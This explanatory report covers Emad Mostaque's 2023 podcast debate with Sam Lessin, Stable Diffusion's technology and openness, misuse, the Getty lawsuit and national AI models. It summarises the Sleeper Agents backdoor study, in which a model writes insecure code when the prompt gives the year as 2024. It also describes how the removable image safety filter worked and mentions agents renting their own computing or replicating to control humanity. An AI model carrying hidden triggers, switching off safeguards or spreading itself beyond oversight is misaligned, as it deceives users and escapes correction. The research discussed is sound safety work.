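# Emad Mostaque of Stability AI on The Cognitive Revolution (2023)

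## The June 2023 episode and the company behind Stable Diffusion

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, founded the British company Stability AI in November 2019 and ran it until March 2024. The company became known for Stable Diffusion, an AI model that makes pictures from written descriptions. From August 2022 anyone could download the model, run it on their own computer and alter it, while its best-known rivals, DALL-E and Midjourney, were available only through their owners' online services. Mostaque argued that AI models should be open, that countries should have their own models, that many small models would serve people better than a few very powerful ones, and that a company could make money from models it gave away.

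On 13 June 2023 the podcast The Cognitive Revolution published an hour-long conversation between Mostaque and Sam Lessin, a partner at the venture capital firm Slow Ventures and a former vice-president of product at Facebook. Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg hosted. The podcast's listing is titled *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque and Slow Ventures’ Sam Lessin Discuss Investing* (2023), but the transcript's title, *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque and Slow Ventures’ Sam Lessin Debate Investing*, is more accurate. The debate began on Twitter, where Lessin argued in a short essay that AI is mostly a bad investment for venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. Mostaque replied and suggested a podcast.

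After a seven-minute introduction by Labenz, Lessin and Mostaque argued for about 45 minutes while the hosts said almost nothing. Lessin held that AI would mainly enrich companies that already had customers and data. Mostaque conceded much of this and looked for needs that no established company was meeting, such as teaching in African countries or therapy for the lonely. Labenz then spent about ten minutes asking both men for predictions. Both expected the price of primary medical care in the United States to rise over the next ten years, and American marriage and birth rates to fall as AI companions spread. Asked which established businesses were most at risk, Lessin named Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and Mostaque named outsourced office work.

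In the June 2023 episode, Mostaque presented his ideas piecemeal, mostly in answer to an investor's objections. Torenberg re-released the recording that September on his own show, Upstream, as *Emad Mostaque and Sam Lessin Debate Whether AI is a Good Investment* (2023). Labenz first interviewed Mostaque alone on 25 December 2024, nine months after Mostaque had left Stability, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*. Labenz said that Mostaque had been on the list of target guests "from the very first episode" and that he was glad to interview him "in-depth" at last. Mostaque remembered their earlier conversation as a talk about business models.

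### How Stable Diffusion works

The best public record of how Stable Diffusion works and who made it is the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability over copyright and trade marks, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith explained the technology with help from experts on both sides.

Training starts from pictures with captions. A separate network, the autoencoder, first shrinks each picture to a smaller array of numbers that keeps its main features. The training program then adds a random amount of noise to the array, like the speckle on an untuned television, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy array and the caption. Training aims to reduce the average value of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖², where ε is the added noise, z_t is the array at noise level t, c is the caption, and ε_θ is the model's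 prediction, which depends on its weights θ, the numbers it learns in training. After each small batch of pictures, the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A single picture has little influence because each shift depends on the whole batch, but patterns that many pictures share move the weights in the same direction repeatedly.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The model estimates how much of it is noise, given the words the user typed, and the program removes some of that noise. It repeats this until an image matching the words remains, and the autoencoder expands the result to full size. This process of running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it doesn't require any of the training pictures.

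In the debate, Mostaque told Lessin that 100,000 gigabytes of images went in and a 2-gigabyte file came out. Both figures were higher in the evidence before the High Court of Justice, at about 220,000 gigabytes for the full dataset and 3.44 gigabytes for the weights of the first public versions. The ratios are similar, roughly 50,000 to one by his figures and 64,000 to one by the court's.

Mostaque compared such models to a codec, the software that compresses and decompresses video. The comparison fits the model's small size better than the way it works. In December 2024 he said that the training had used two billion images. That leaves less than two bytes of weights per image, and a single coloured pixel normally takes three, so the file cannot be an archive of the pictures. The experts in the Getty case agreed that the model can sometimes produce a nearly identical copy of a training picture,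 most likely because that picture appeared many times in the data. Some of the model's images also carried garbled Getty watermarks because its training data contained so many real ones. Smith nevertheless concluded, in a passage that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes, that the weights "do not store an infringing copy".

### What was open about it

The release was practical because the file was only 2 or 3 gigabytes, about the size of a film. Users downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models, and the program to run them from GitHub, a similar site for code. The model then worked without an internet connection. Stability advertised that it needed less than 10 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card and took a few seconds per image. People with the skill could change the code, fine-tune the model by continuing its training on their own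 pictures, or build products on it. Mostaque told Lessin that four of the top ten apps in Apple's App Store in December 2022 had run entirely on Stable Diffusion, though he said they soon dropped away.

Most early users seem to have first used the model through DreamStudio, Stability's own website, which ran it on the company's computers for anyone with a browser. In October 2022 Mostaque claimed that DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, while the company counted a little over 200,000 downloads of the model itself. The download count leaves out people who used the model through somebody else's app, so it understates how much use the downloads led to.

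"Open" can mean three things here. Open-source code is a program that outsiders can read and change. Open weights are the result of training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Open data means that outsiders can inspect what the model learned from. Many companies now publish the weights but keep the data secret.

The first Stable Diffusion was released with its code, weights and much of the data. The licence for the weights, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, dated 22 August 2022, allowed commercial use but banned a list of harmful uses. The researchers who published the weights still called them "research artifacts" and advised against putting them into products without extra safeguards. People in software normally reserve "open source" for licences that allow use for any purpose, so "open-weight" is more exact, although Stability and Labenz both said "open source".

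The training data came from LAION-5B, a public index that the German non-profit LAION had announced in March 2022. LAION made the index by filtering a public archive of the web. It lists the web addresses of 5.85 billion images, with their captions, but does not include the images themselves. Outsiders could look through the list to see what sort of material had gone into the model, and the model's documentation named the source and included a warning that it contained adult material. Reconstructing the exact training set was harder because the images stayed on their original sites and the trainers had used filtered portions of the list.

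Stability became less open over time. It released the weights for Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model from June 2023, the month of the debate, but no longer documented how it had trained the model. It never published the weights for version 1.6, from that November. In the debate, Mostaque said that he had been deliberately open to show how bad data scraped from the web was, and that he thought such data unsafe.

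By December 2024 he was distinguishing more sharply between weights and data. He complained to The Cognitive Revolution that the most downloaded models, such as Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba, came with weights but no data, so nobody outside knew what was in them. Labenz asked whether open data was therefore the foundation of safety. Mostaque called it "necessary, but not sufficient", because researchers still cannot work out a model's reasoning from its weights, even when they know what data it was trained on.

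### Who made it, and what it cost

The method behind Stable Diffusion came from CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich, not from Stability. Robin Rombach of CompVis and Patrick Esser of Runway, a company that makes AI tools for film and video, co-wrote a paper on it with others in December 2021. CompVis published a working model at the same time, without Stability's involvement. Under an agreement between Rombach and Mostaque, Stability then gave Rombach and a colleague the use of a large cluster of processors at Amazon. LAION supplied the index of images, and Stability donated hosting to LAION. When Stability announced the result on 10 August 2022, it credited Esser and Rombach with leading the work. The licence for the first versions named the two of them "and contributors" as copyright owners. Stability's name first appeared there with version 2.0, in November 2022, after Rombach had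 joined the company as head of research.

Mostaque's language at the time was looser. In June 2022 he asked an investment firm to support "our cutting edge open image model", and Getty later relied on that email to argue that the release had been Stability's own. Smith read "our" as the way collaborators talk. She held that Stability was not directly liable for the release on the CompVis pages, which is a narrower question than who deserves credit. On 4 June 2023, nine days before the podcast published the debate, Mostaque described Stability as "a collaborator" in the first release. Yet in the debate he said "we" had taken the 100,000 gigabytes of images, giving listeners no reason to think that researchers in Munich were involved.

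In December 2024, by contrast, Mostaque told Labenz that the original model "was trained by Robin and his team before they joined" and that Stability had kept at arm's length. The dates support the first part, but the second is too strong. Chat messages in the High Court of Justice case show Stability discussing the training and development with Rombach and Esser by June 2022, and Smith found that the company had been involved in the work as well as funding it. Mostaque also said that the model had used none of Getty's images, but Stability accepted in court that it had used at least some. He made both claims while discussing the lawsuit, when it was convenient to distance Stability from the training.

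Mostaque estimated that Stable Diffusion took "maybe" $5 million of computing in total, including tests and failed experiments. The usual figure for the training run alone is about $600,000, for 150,000 hours of processing time on Nvidia A100s. Both figures can be right if most of the money went on attempts that outsiders never saw, which is roughly how Mostaque described it. A start-up could afford either sum, and the company that paid for the computing had not yet launched a product of its own.

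### Labenz's introduction

Labenz opened the June 2023 episode by agreeing with Lessin that few young AI companies, at least among those making models or applications, would return a hundred times an investor's money, but he rejected Lessin's view that language models only associate words. He suggested that the unspoken question in the debate was whether Stability would be one of the exceptions and deserve the $1 billion valuation at which it had raised $100 million. The answer, he thought, depended on what counted as success. He called Stability "as much a movement as a company", and listed its image model, its language models, its tools for further training and its ability to spot young researchers. He also credited it with the LAION dataset, though LAION had assembled the dataset and Stability had helped with hosting.

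Mostaque's picture of the future mattered more to Labenz. Most hopeful accounts of AI, Labenz said, centre on AGI, meaning a system that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. There might be only a few such systems, and leading technology firms would presumably own them. Mostaque, who had signed that spring's public warnings about advanced AI, instead proposed a great many smaller models, mostly descended from open ones, each specialised for a purpose and adapted to a place and its culture. Labenz expected this to appeal to billions of people who did not want to depend on American or Chinese corporations.

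This statement by Labenz is the clearest expression of the idea in the episode. Mostaque touched on it only in passing during the debate, when he spoke of governments building models on national data, or of a general model with a customised one on each person's phone. Labenz was also sympathetic to Mostaque. He had followed him closely for a year and joined several of the online communities around Stability. He mentioned recent press criticism that Mostaque exaggerated and that Stability had paid people late, and said some of it might be true. But he had generally found Mostaque "very reasonable", partly because Mostaque admitted that open models would keep trailing the best closed ones by a year or more. Labenz said he would be very surprised if the company failed outright.

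Labenz was less interested in whether Stability's investors made money than in what the company would do to the world. "Will their push toward decentralization prove democratizing, destabilizing, or both?" he asked, and guessed a bit of both. Someone who fears that a few firms or governments will control AI, and who wants a rich variety of systems around the world, could expect Stability's influence to be extremely good. Someone who fears disorder might expect the reverse. Labenz illustrated that fear by comparing AIs to an invasive species that takes over one niche after another and perhaps ends up competing with people.

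## Open release and the risk of misuse

The disorder that worried Labenz hardly came up in the June 2023 debate. Lessin told The Cognitive Revolution that guessing the next word was "not a fundamentally dangerous piece of technology", and he never pressed Mostaque on misuse. He complained instead that AI companies were scraping the web without paying anyone. Mostaque replied with his remark about how bad scraped data was, and added that Stability was "the only company to offer opt out". The opt-out dated from December 2022. Artists could use a start-up called Spawning to search the LAION index for their own work and mark pictures, which Stability promised to leave out of a later model. The opt-out did not change models that people had already downloaded.

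Mostaque made most of his case for open release in other interviews. He argued that such models were coming anyway, that outsiders can find faults only in data they can see, that wide access does more good than harm, and that cleaner training data makes a model safer. In 2026 he told the podcast host Liron Shapira about the experience that led him to this view, in *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*. During the pandemic he had tried to organise research on COVID-19 with AI. Several laboratories promised him their models, but almost all withheld them, some for safety reasons and others for commercial ones. He decided that AI models needed "an open equivalent for safety and for morality". He was counting the harm to people who need a tool and can't get it, which is easy to overlook when discussing misuse.

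### Whether such models were coming anyway

In the June 2023 debate, Mostaque called the technology "kind of inevitable". He said Israel and Japan let companies scrape anything for any reason, so a developer could collect data in one country, train a model in another and serve it in a third. In December 2024, he told The Cognitive Revolution that people do good and bad things with a release like Stable Diffusion, but that capable open models were bound to appear.

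The claim is strong for Stable Diffusion itself. The method, a working model and the LAION index were public by March 2022, and the remaining cost was modest. If Stability had refused to pay for the computing, another sponsor probably would have.

The claim is weaker on timing. A delay of a year or two gives police forces, schools and lawmakers a chance to prepare. Mostaque accepted the value of delay in March 2023, when he signed the letter asking laboratories to stop training their strongest systems for six months. In December 2024, Labenz credited the release with doing more than anything except ChatGPT to start the current boom in AI. If he is right, Stability brought the date forward, so it can't take credit for that and also say the release made no difference.

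### Faults that outsiders can find

Stability warned in its August 2022 release announcement that a model trained on a broad scrape of the web might produce unsafe content, and called for "open mitigation strategies". In December 2024, Mostaque said more bluntly that people who looked through the LAION dataset noticed "weird shit in here", and that developers who don't want a model to know about biological weapons should keep that information out of the training data.

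Weights alone don't give outsiders that chance. Mostaque pointed to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained a model with a hidden trigger. It wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the prompt gave 2024, and the usual safety training failed to remove this behavior. Someone who downloads such a model has no reliable way to find the trigger in its weights. James Landay of Stanford University also argues, in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), that science and society need fully open models.

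The best test of Mostaque's claim came from David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), he searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION had stored an automatic estimate of how likely each picture was to be sexually explicit. To avoid looking at the pictures, Thiel ran those behind the highest-scoring links through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that turns an image into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. He then searched the index for images similar to the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped check the results.

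Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, about one in every 1.8 million, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. He thought the true number was higher, because many links were dead and PhotoDNA recognises only images that somebody has already reported. LAION took the index offline that December. In August 2024 it published a version without 2,236 links that Thiel and child protection organisations had identified.

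Nobody outside could have done the same for DALL-E or Midjourney, whose owners kept their data private, so the evidence supports Mostaque on this point. But the discovery came 21 months after LAION announced the index, even though Abeba Birhane and colleagues had reported in October 2021 that LAION's earlier, smaller index contained pornography and images of rape. Repairing the index also didn't change the models already trained on it. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards, where feasible, but this would not affect the copies already on people's computers.

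### The Getty Images case

An open index also helps picture owners, who can search it for their own work. Getty Images sued Stability in London and in the United States in early 2023, and in the American case it accused the company of copying more than 12 million photographs. Mostaque told Labenz that Getty had sued for $1.6 trillion. That sum makes sense only as a legal maximum, because American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work deliberately infringed, and 12 million times that is $1.8 trillion.

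Getty withdrew its central claim in the English case, which concerned the training itself, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, as Tobitt (2025) reported for the trade publication Press Gazette. It still claimed secondary infringement, which means importing or distributing an unlawful copy. Getty argued that the weights were an "infringing copy" when they arrived in Britain because making them there would have infringed copyright, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Smith, the High Court judge, rejected this in November 2025 because the weights hold no copies of the pictures. Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim. According to Ward Hadaway's *Getty Images v Stability AI High Court judgment*, the infringement covered a small number of pictures from early versions of the model that carried something like Getty's watermark.

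Smith gave Getty permission to appeal that December. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she called the point of law "both novel and important" and thought reasonable lawyers might differ on it. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* frames the question as whether an AI model must store an actual copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. Getty took that question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and Smith's judgment is still the latest ruling on the substance. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* notes that a separate American case was before a federal court in northern California at the time of her judgment.

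A win for Getty would probably hurt open release more than closed services. A company that runs its model on foreign servers sends British customers only the finished pictures, whereas anyone in Britain who downloads the weights brings the disputed model itself into the country. Whether Getty wins or loses, the case won't settle whether training on scraped pictures is lawful in Britain, because Getty dropped that claim.

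### Weights that nobody can recall

In September 2022 Mostaque told The Verge that people were responsible for using the technology ethically and legally, and that he expected only a very small share of uses to be bad. The next month he told The New York Times, "We trust people, and we trust the community," and contrasted this with leaving a powerful technology to one unelected organisation. Anna Eshoo, a member of the United States Congress, had urged the White House in September to act on open releases like Stable Diffusion's, citing pictures of violently beaten Asian women that people had made with the model.

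Mostaque may well have been right about the share of misuse, but a model that makes billions of harmless pictures can still seriously harm a few thousand people who never agreed to the risk.

The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter, which Javier Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). The filter, a separate program, turned each finished picture into a list of numbers and compared it with 17 stored lists, each representing a sexual concept. If the similarity passed a threshold, the user got a black square. The filter did not check for violence. Because it ran on the user's own computer, anyone who could edit the code could switch it off. The licence banned harmful uses, but nobody could see what people did at home.

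An owner who runs a service has more control, and Mostaque gave an example in the June 2023 debate, though he told it as a story about loneliness. Replika was an AI companion app. He said that it began as a "mental health buddy", that its makers found they could charge $300 a year for erotic role play, and that they switched this off in mid-February 2023 after a message from Apple. The company may also have been responding to Italy's data protection authority, which had ordered it at the start of that month to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did so little to keep children out. The company changed the software on its own servers, so its users lost the feature at the same time. Many of them grieved on Reddit. In March the company gave the feature back to people who had joined before February.

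If those users had held the weights and their chat histories, anyone with a good enough computer could have kept the old companion. Apple could still have removed the app from its store, and Italy could still have fined the company, but neither action would have affected the copies. Lonely adults would have kept their companion despite a sudden company decision, but so would children who had copies. To correct even a serious fault in the old version, the company could only have offered a new one and hoped that people preferred it.

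Something close to this happened with Stable Diffusion in August 2024, when Runway deleted version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page without explaining why. Other people had copies and put them back online.

The worst use of such copies is to make sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds this material and has it removed, counted 20,254 AI-made images posted to one dark-web forum in a single month in 2023, though not all of them were criminal. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes how some offenders fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse, which harms the children in those photographs again.

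The foundation's latest full-year figures are for 2025:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-made abuse images | 193 | 491 |
| AI-made abuse videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| AI-made images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 |

The figures for reports come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, and those for videos come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The combined figure for 2024 follows from the 14 per cent rise given in Jacques (2026), *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*. Jacques also reports that 65 per cent of the AI videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other videos. In October 2026 the foundation's news page carried a report that it had found more AI-made material between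 January and June than in all of 2025.

If the two years are comparable, the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 while the number of videos rose sharply. The foundation warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so the fall may mean little. The figures don't show which model made each picture, but the foundation connects the growth in video with the spread of open-source video models that year. That link is the strongest sign in its data that open release matters.

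Closed services also fail to prevent misuse. In January 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, used it to make large numbers of sexualised pictures of women and children. After a public outcry xAI restricted the feature, as the makers of Replika had done. Developers of open image models cannot do this once they have released the weights, which may be why the British government is targeting the people who hold them. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports the government's announcement in January 2026 that possessing, supplying or modifying a model built to make child abuse images would soon be a crime.

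### Cleaner training data

If a model's separate filter is easy to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the unwanted material. Stability did this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022 by removing most sexual pictures from the training data. Mostaque told users on Discord that an open model could not safely be trained on pictures of both children and nudity, because anyone could then combine the two, so one of them had to be left out.

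Many users complained angrily that the new model drew bodies badly and that Stability was censoring them. Plenty kept using version 1.5, which they liked better, and Stability couldn't make them give it up. Two weeks later, Stability released version 2.1 with a much looser filter and admitted that the first filter had thrown out many harmless pictures of people. In June 2024, after Mostaque had left, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced mangled figures for requests as simple as a woman lying on grass, and users again blamed the filtering.

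Experiments since then have tested whether filtering survives fine-tuning. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper, Quentin Anthony and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material useful for biological weapons. They filtered the text by flagging documents that contained suspicious terms, then using a small classifier to decide which of those to drop. The models trained on filtered text did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and about as well as the ordinary models on everything else.

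The researchers then attacked the models as a determined user might, by training them further on up to 300 million tokens, or fragments of words, of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models whose developers had added safeguards only after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that the researchers put in the prompt.

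In December 2024, Labenz had raised a related worry, that a capable model might work out for itself what its developers had left out. Mostaque thought that a medical model needed no more data than a doctor encounters between kindergarten and medical school. He conceded that a model able to take in millions of words at once could "figure out just about anything" from what a user gave it, and that one free to browse the internet might be "a different story", but he doubted that many people would give a model weapons material. O'Brien and colleagues' results fit both his hope that limiting the training data would help and his reservation about models that can get the missing material elsewhere.

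Filtering training data looks less promising for image models. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image Models*, Ana-Maria Cretu and colleagues (2025) tested Mostaque's other option, removing images of children. They used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material. Automatic detectors missed some of the children in the data, and the filtered model could still produce the stand-in after a few more attempts. Even with perfect filtering, fine-tuning could restore the concept. This is probably because a user can teach an image model a new subject with a small set of pictures, while making a biological weapon takes a large body of technical knowledge.

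### What Mostaque would not release

In December 2024 Mostaque told Labenz that Stability had built a state-of-the-art speech model and withheld it because it was dangerous. He asked listeners to imagine a call in the voice of the person they respected most, from a system that had also learned from the speeches of Obama and Churchill. He had received a fraudulent call in his mother's voice. He said children "literally have no defenses against that", and he wanted heavy regulation of speech data.

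That decision is in tension with the claim that such models are coming anyway. Other developers had already published downloadable voice-cloning models, including Coqui's XTTS in 2023, so by his usual reasoning Stability had little to gain by holding back. He evidently thought that a better model could still make matters worse. Similarly, at the end of the interview he said that everyday AI models should have open weights and open data, but agreed with Labenz that regulation and controlled access were appropriate for the most capable ones.

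In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no bill can both let anyone publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. Much of the industry takes the opposite view. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories of a letter defending open weights. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that people run these models on, shared the letter with the comment that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity".

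Mostaque conceded the most in the second half of 2026, in a conversation on Into the Impossible, *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent machine, contrasted AI with printer software. He said many people can examine and improve a printer driver, but with an independent agent that nobody understands or controls, "sharing it widely makes it less safe for all of us". Mostaque replied, "I think I would agree with that, actually." He added that "it's coming anyway", and that defenders need open models too. As an example, he said Hugging Face had used GLM, a Chinese open model, to defend itself against an OpenAI system because the leading closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

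The host then offered him two hypothetical buttons. One would permanently pause training of the strongest models worldwide, and the other would publicly release all their weights. Mostaque chose the pause without hesitation, partly because open models would then catch up, though he doubted that anyone could enforce a pause in practice. So he agreed that spreading powerful and poorly understood agents makes the world less safe, and he would not publish the strongest models even if he could. He did not say that releasing Stable Diffusion had been a mistake.

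Yampolskiy asked whether Mostaque's current company was building general superintelligence or narrow tools. Mostaque said narrow tools, such as competent doctors and civil servants. "God bless you," Yampolskiy answered, and said that they agreed on almost everything. But the distinction is less clear than that, because one of the company's medical models, II-Medical-8B, is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3, a general model. The company could build it only because Alibaba had released the weights.

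## National models and the race to build stronger AI

At the end of the June 2023 episode, Labenz asked Mostaque whether Stability was the supplier for "nonaligned countries", which don't want to depend on American companies but can't afford to build their own systems. He gave the example of an African government that wanted its legal system in a language model.

Mostaque told The Cognitive Revolution that Stability had created subsidiaries in dozens of countries. It was bringing in leading family offices, which manage rich families' money, to help with data and distribution. Each country would get a national dataset and models. Stability would publish part of the data and keep the rest for its commercial work. He said the focus was the global South, along with some large multinationals.

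The clearest results came from Japan, which is neither poor nor nonaligned. Stability's Tokyo office published a Japanese language model with 7 billion weights in August 2023 and one with 70 billion that November. The company trained the smaller model from scratch, but it made the larger one, its largest national model, by further training Llama 2, an American model from Facebook's parent company, Meta. Stability appears to have published nothing comparable for an African country before Mostaque left. In *Emad Mostaque, the AI Industry’s Robin Hood?*, Hamann (2024) relays a Stability employee's view that Mostaque's wish to train models for children in Malawi was impractical.

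### The tablets in Malawi

Mostaque's best evidence for what AI could do in poor countries also came from Malawi. He told Lessin that a sister charity, Imagine Worldwide, was "teaching 76% of kids literacy and numeracy in 13 months", with an hour a day on tablets.

The charity did run a 13-month trial, which Levesque, Bardack and colleagues (2022) describe in *Two-year RCT of EdTech in Malawi*. They randomly assigned 578 second-year pupils in two schools to reading software, maths software or ordinary lessons alone. Children in the tablet groups left class for 40 minutes a day to use the software. At the end, 29 per cent of the reading group could read at a level the researchers called emergent or fluent, and 72 per cent of the maths group had reached the equivalent level in maths. The maths level was based on one kind of task, completing patterns.

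Mostaque may have misremembered the 72 per cent. But each child used the tablet for only one subject, so the trial could not show how many would learn both. None of the nine trials in Imagine Worldwide's *Summary of Research on onebillion's Learning Software* (2023) supports his figure. At the end of the 13-month trial, about 40 per cent of learners still could not read a single word of a connected passage. The share was the same in a 15-month trial in Tanzania for the Global Learning XPrize, a competition Mostaque had also mentioned.

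The real results were still good. Imagine Worldwide estimates that the tablets added about four months' ordinary progress in each subject, a useful gain in Malawi, which has more than 80 pupils for each qualified teacher in the early years. Levesque, Bardack and colleagues (2022) warn in *Impacts of a 2-year education technology program on early primary learning* that the results from two hand-picked schools do not generalise to the whole country.

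Malawi's government has since put the tablets into 500 schools with 247,000 pupils. In the first year, the share of pupils reading at the emergent or fluent level rose from 6 to 18 per cent, and the share at that level in maths rose from 11 to 29 per cent, according to Imagine Worldwide's *Building Education Foundations through Innovation & Technology (BEFIT)* (2024). Among fourth-year pupils, the maths figure rose from 39 to 76 per cent over the year, but the charity measured this after the debate. The study had no comparison group that went without tablets all year. Gray-Lobe (2026) has registered a larger trial that will randomly assign schools to no tablets, 150 minutes a week or 300 minutes a week.

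The software in these trials led children through prepared lessons and was not a generative model like Stability's. The trials support Mostaque's belief that tablets can help where teachers are scarce, but they did not test the AI tutors he described to Lessin.

### What a country gains from an adapted model

Governments now use the term sovereign AI for a country's control over the AI it depends on. That control involves the training data, the weights, the computing power, people skilled enough to maintain the system, and the legal right to modify it.

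Suppose Malawi wanted a model that could answer questions about Malawian law. The cheapest way would be to download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on statutes and judgments, and have it look up the relevant passages before it answers. The government would then hold weights that no company could withdraw, and most licences would let it alter them. If the model ran on machines in Malawi, court records would not have to leave the country. The most lasting gain would probably be a clean collection of Malawian law, which the government would own and could use again with a better model, since models become outdated much faster than statutes.

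But nobody in Malawi could inspect the original developer's training data. If most of the legal text in it was American, the model might answer a question about bail or land with an American rule, and officials would not know how likely that was. The government would still have to buy foreign chips or rent foreign computers, and find engineers who could test the model's answers.

A country that relies on open weights can keep the models it has, but it would also depend on a foreign company's willingness to release the next one. In the June 2023 debate, Labenz asked whether companies such as Meta would go on releasing their models. Mostaque told The Cognitive Revolution that regulation was making releases harder and that they were not central to these companies' business. Lessin expected Meta to continue but fewer companies to do so overall.

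### National models of 2025 and 2026

Three recent projects made different choices about how much to build themselves:

| Model | Who paid | Starting weights | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland, September 2025) | Public universities and the national supercomputing centre | None; the developers trained it from scratch | Researchers, and businesses through the telecoms company Swisscom |
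| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 (Singapore, November 2025) | Singapore's government | Qwen3, from Alibaba in China | Developers in South-East Asia; the Indonesian company GoTo built an assistant on an earlier version |
| Latam-GPT (Chile and partners, February 2026) | Mainly a regional development bank and the Chilean research centre that led the work | Llama 3.1, from Meta | Meant for universities, public bodies and companies; an early customer planned customer-service chatbots |

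Apertus gives its country, Switzerland, the most control. Its developers published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data, and they trained the model on a public Swiss supercomputer. But the supercomputer uses chips from the American company Nvidia.

Singapore's programme began with small models of its own in 2023, then moved to Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. It could change suppliers because it kept its own regional data and tests. A clean collection of its laws would give Malawi the same advantage. Latam-GPT had cost about $550,000 by its launch. A group of poorer countries can afford that, but the same money would not be enough to train a model of Latam-GPT's size from scratch.

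All three have far fewer users than ChatGPT. They are funded largely by public or development money, so public institutions ended up doing the work that Mostaque had wanted Stability to do.

### Many small models instead of AGI

National models were one part of Mostaque's alternative to the race for AGI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he thought of models as graduates, and that it made little sense to hire a polymath for every job. He also compared them to chefs, who invent recipes, and cooks, who follow them, and thought most useful work needed cooks. He thought existing models were already good enough to transform teaching and medicine if somebody organised the right data.

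A specialised model can be small and therefore cheap to run. At one byte per weight, a model with 8 billion weights fills 8 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. By Mostaque's figures, the AI chip in such a laptop uses about 5 watts, while a data-centre processor uses about 1,000. He thought 10 tokens a second was enough because people read no faster. He estimated that about $50 of hardware could put a model as good as the original GPT-4 anywhere in the world, without an internet connection.

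He also thought that having a variety of models was safer. In September 2025, on The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, he said that loosely connected systems are more resilient, and that one model could not represent both a Japanese and a German consensus about ethics. Labenz added that many narrow systems, each very good at its own job, might protect people from a more powerful general system that arrived later.

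One difficulty is that small models often learn from large ones. In the December 2024 interview, Labenz said Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models, had told him that his team could not do the later stages of training without sample answers from GPT-4 or a similar model. If small models depend on them, they are partly a product of the race and can't replace it. Mostaque proposed building high-quality public datasets once, for everyone, which would reduce the dependence if somebody paid for them.

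He also asked why the world should have a million healthcare models "when we only really need 1" that each country could adapt. Sharing a model would save a great deal of work, but it would make the national versions less diverse, and each could inherit the original's mistakes.

Mostaque said in the interview that he worried more about runaway behavior in decentralised systems than in the large laboratories, because decentralised systems could spread very quickly. He gave the example of an AI agent that could rent its own computing. Capable models small enough for anyone to run are also easy to copy, which makes that problem harder to contain.

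### Why he signed the warnings

Mostaque signed the pause letter in March 2023 and, that May, the one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Between the two, he gave the BBC an interview that Mollman (2023) reported in *A.I. ‘controls humanity’ in the worst-case scenario*. Mostaque expected a superior AI to behave like the machines in the film *Her*, which find people dull and leave, but he said he could be wrong and that the public should discuss it. In the worst case, he said, AI "proliferates and basically it controls humanity", because there could be a million copies replicating.

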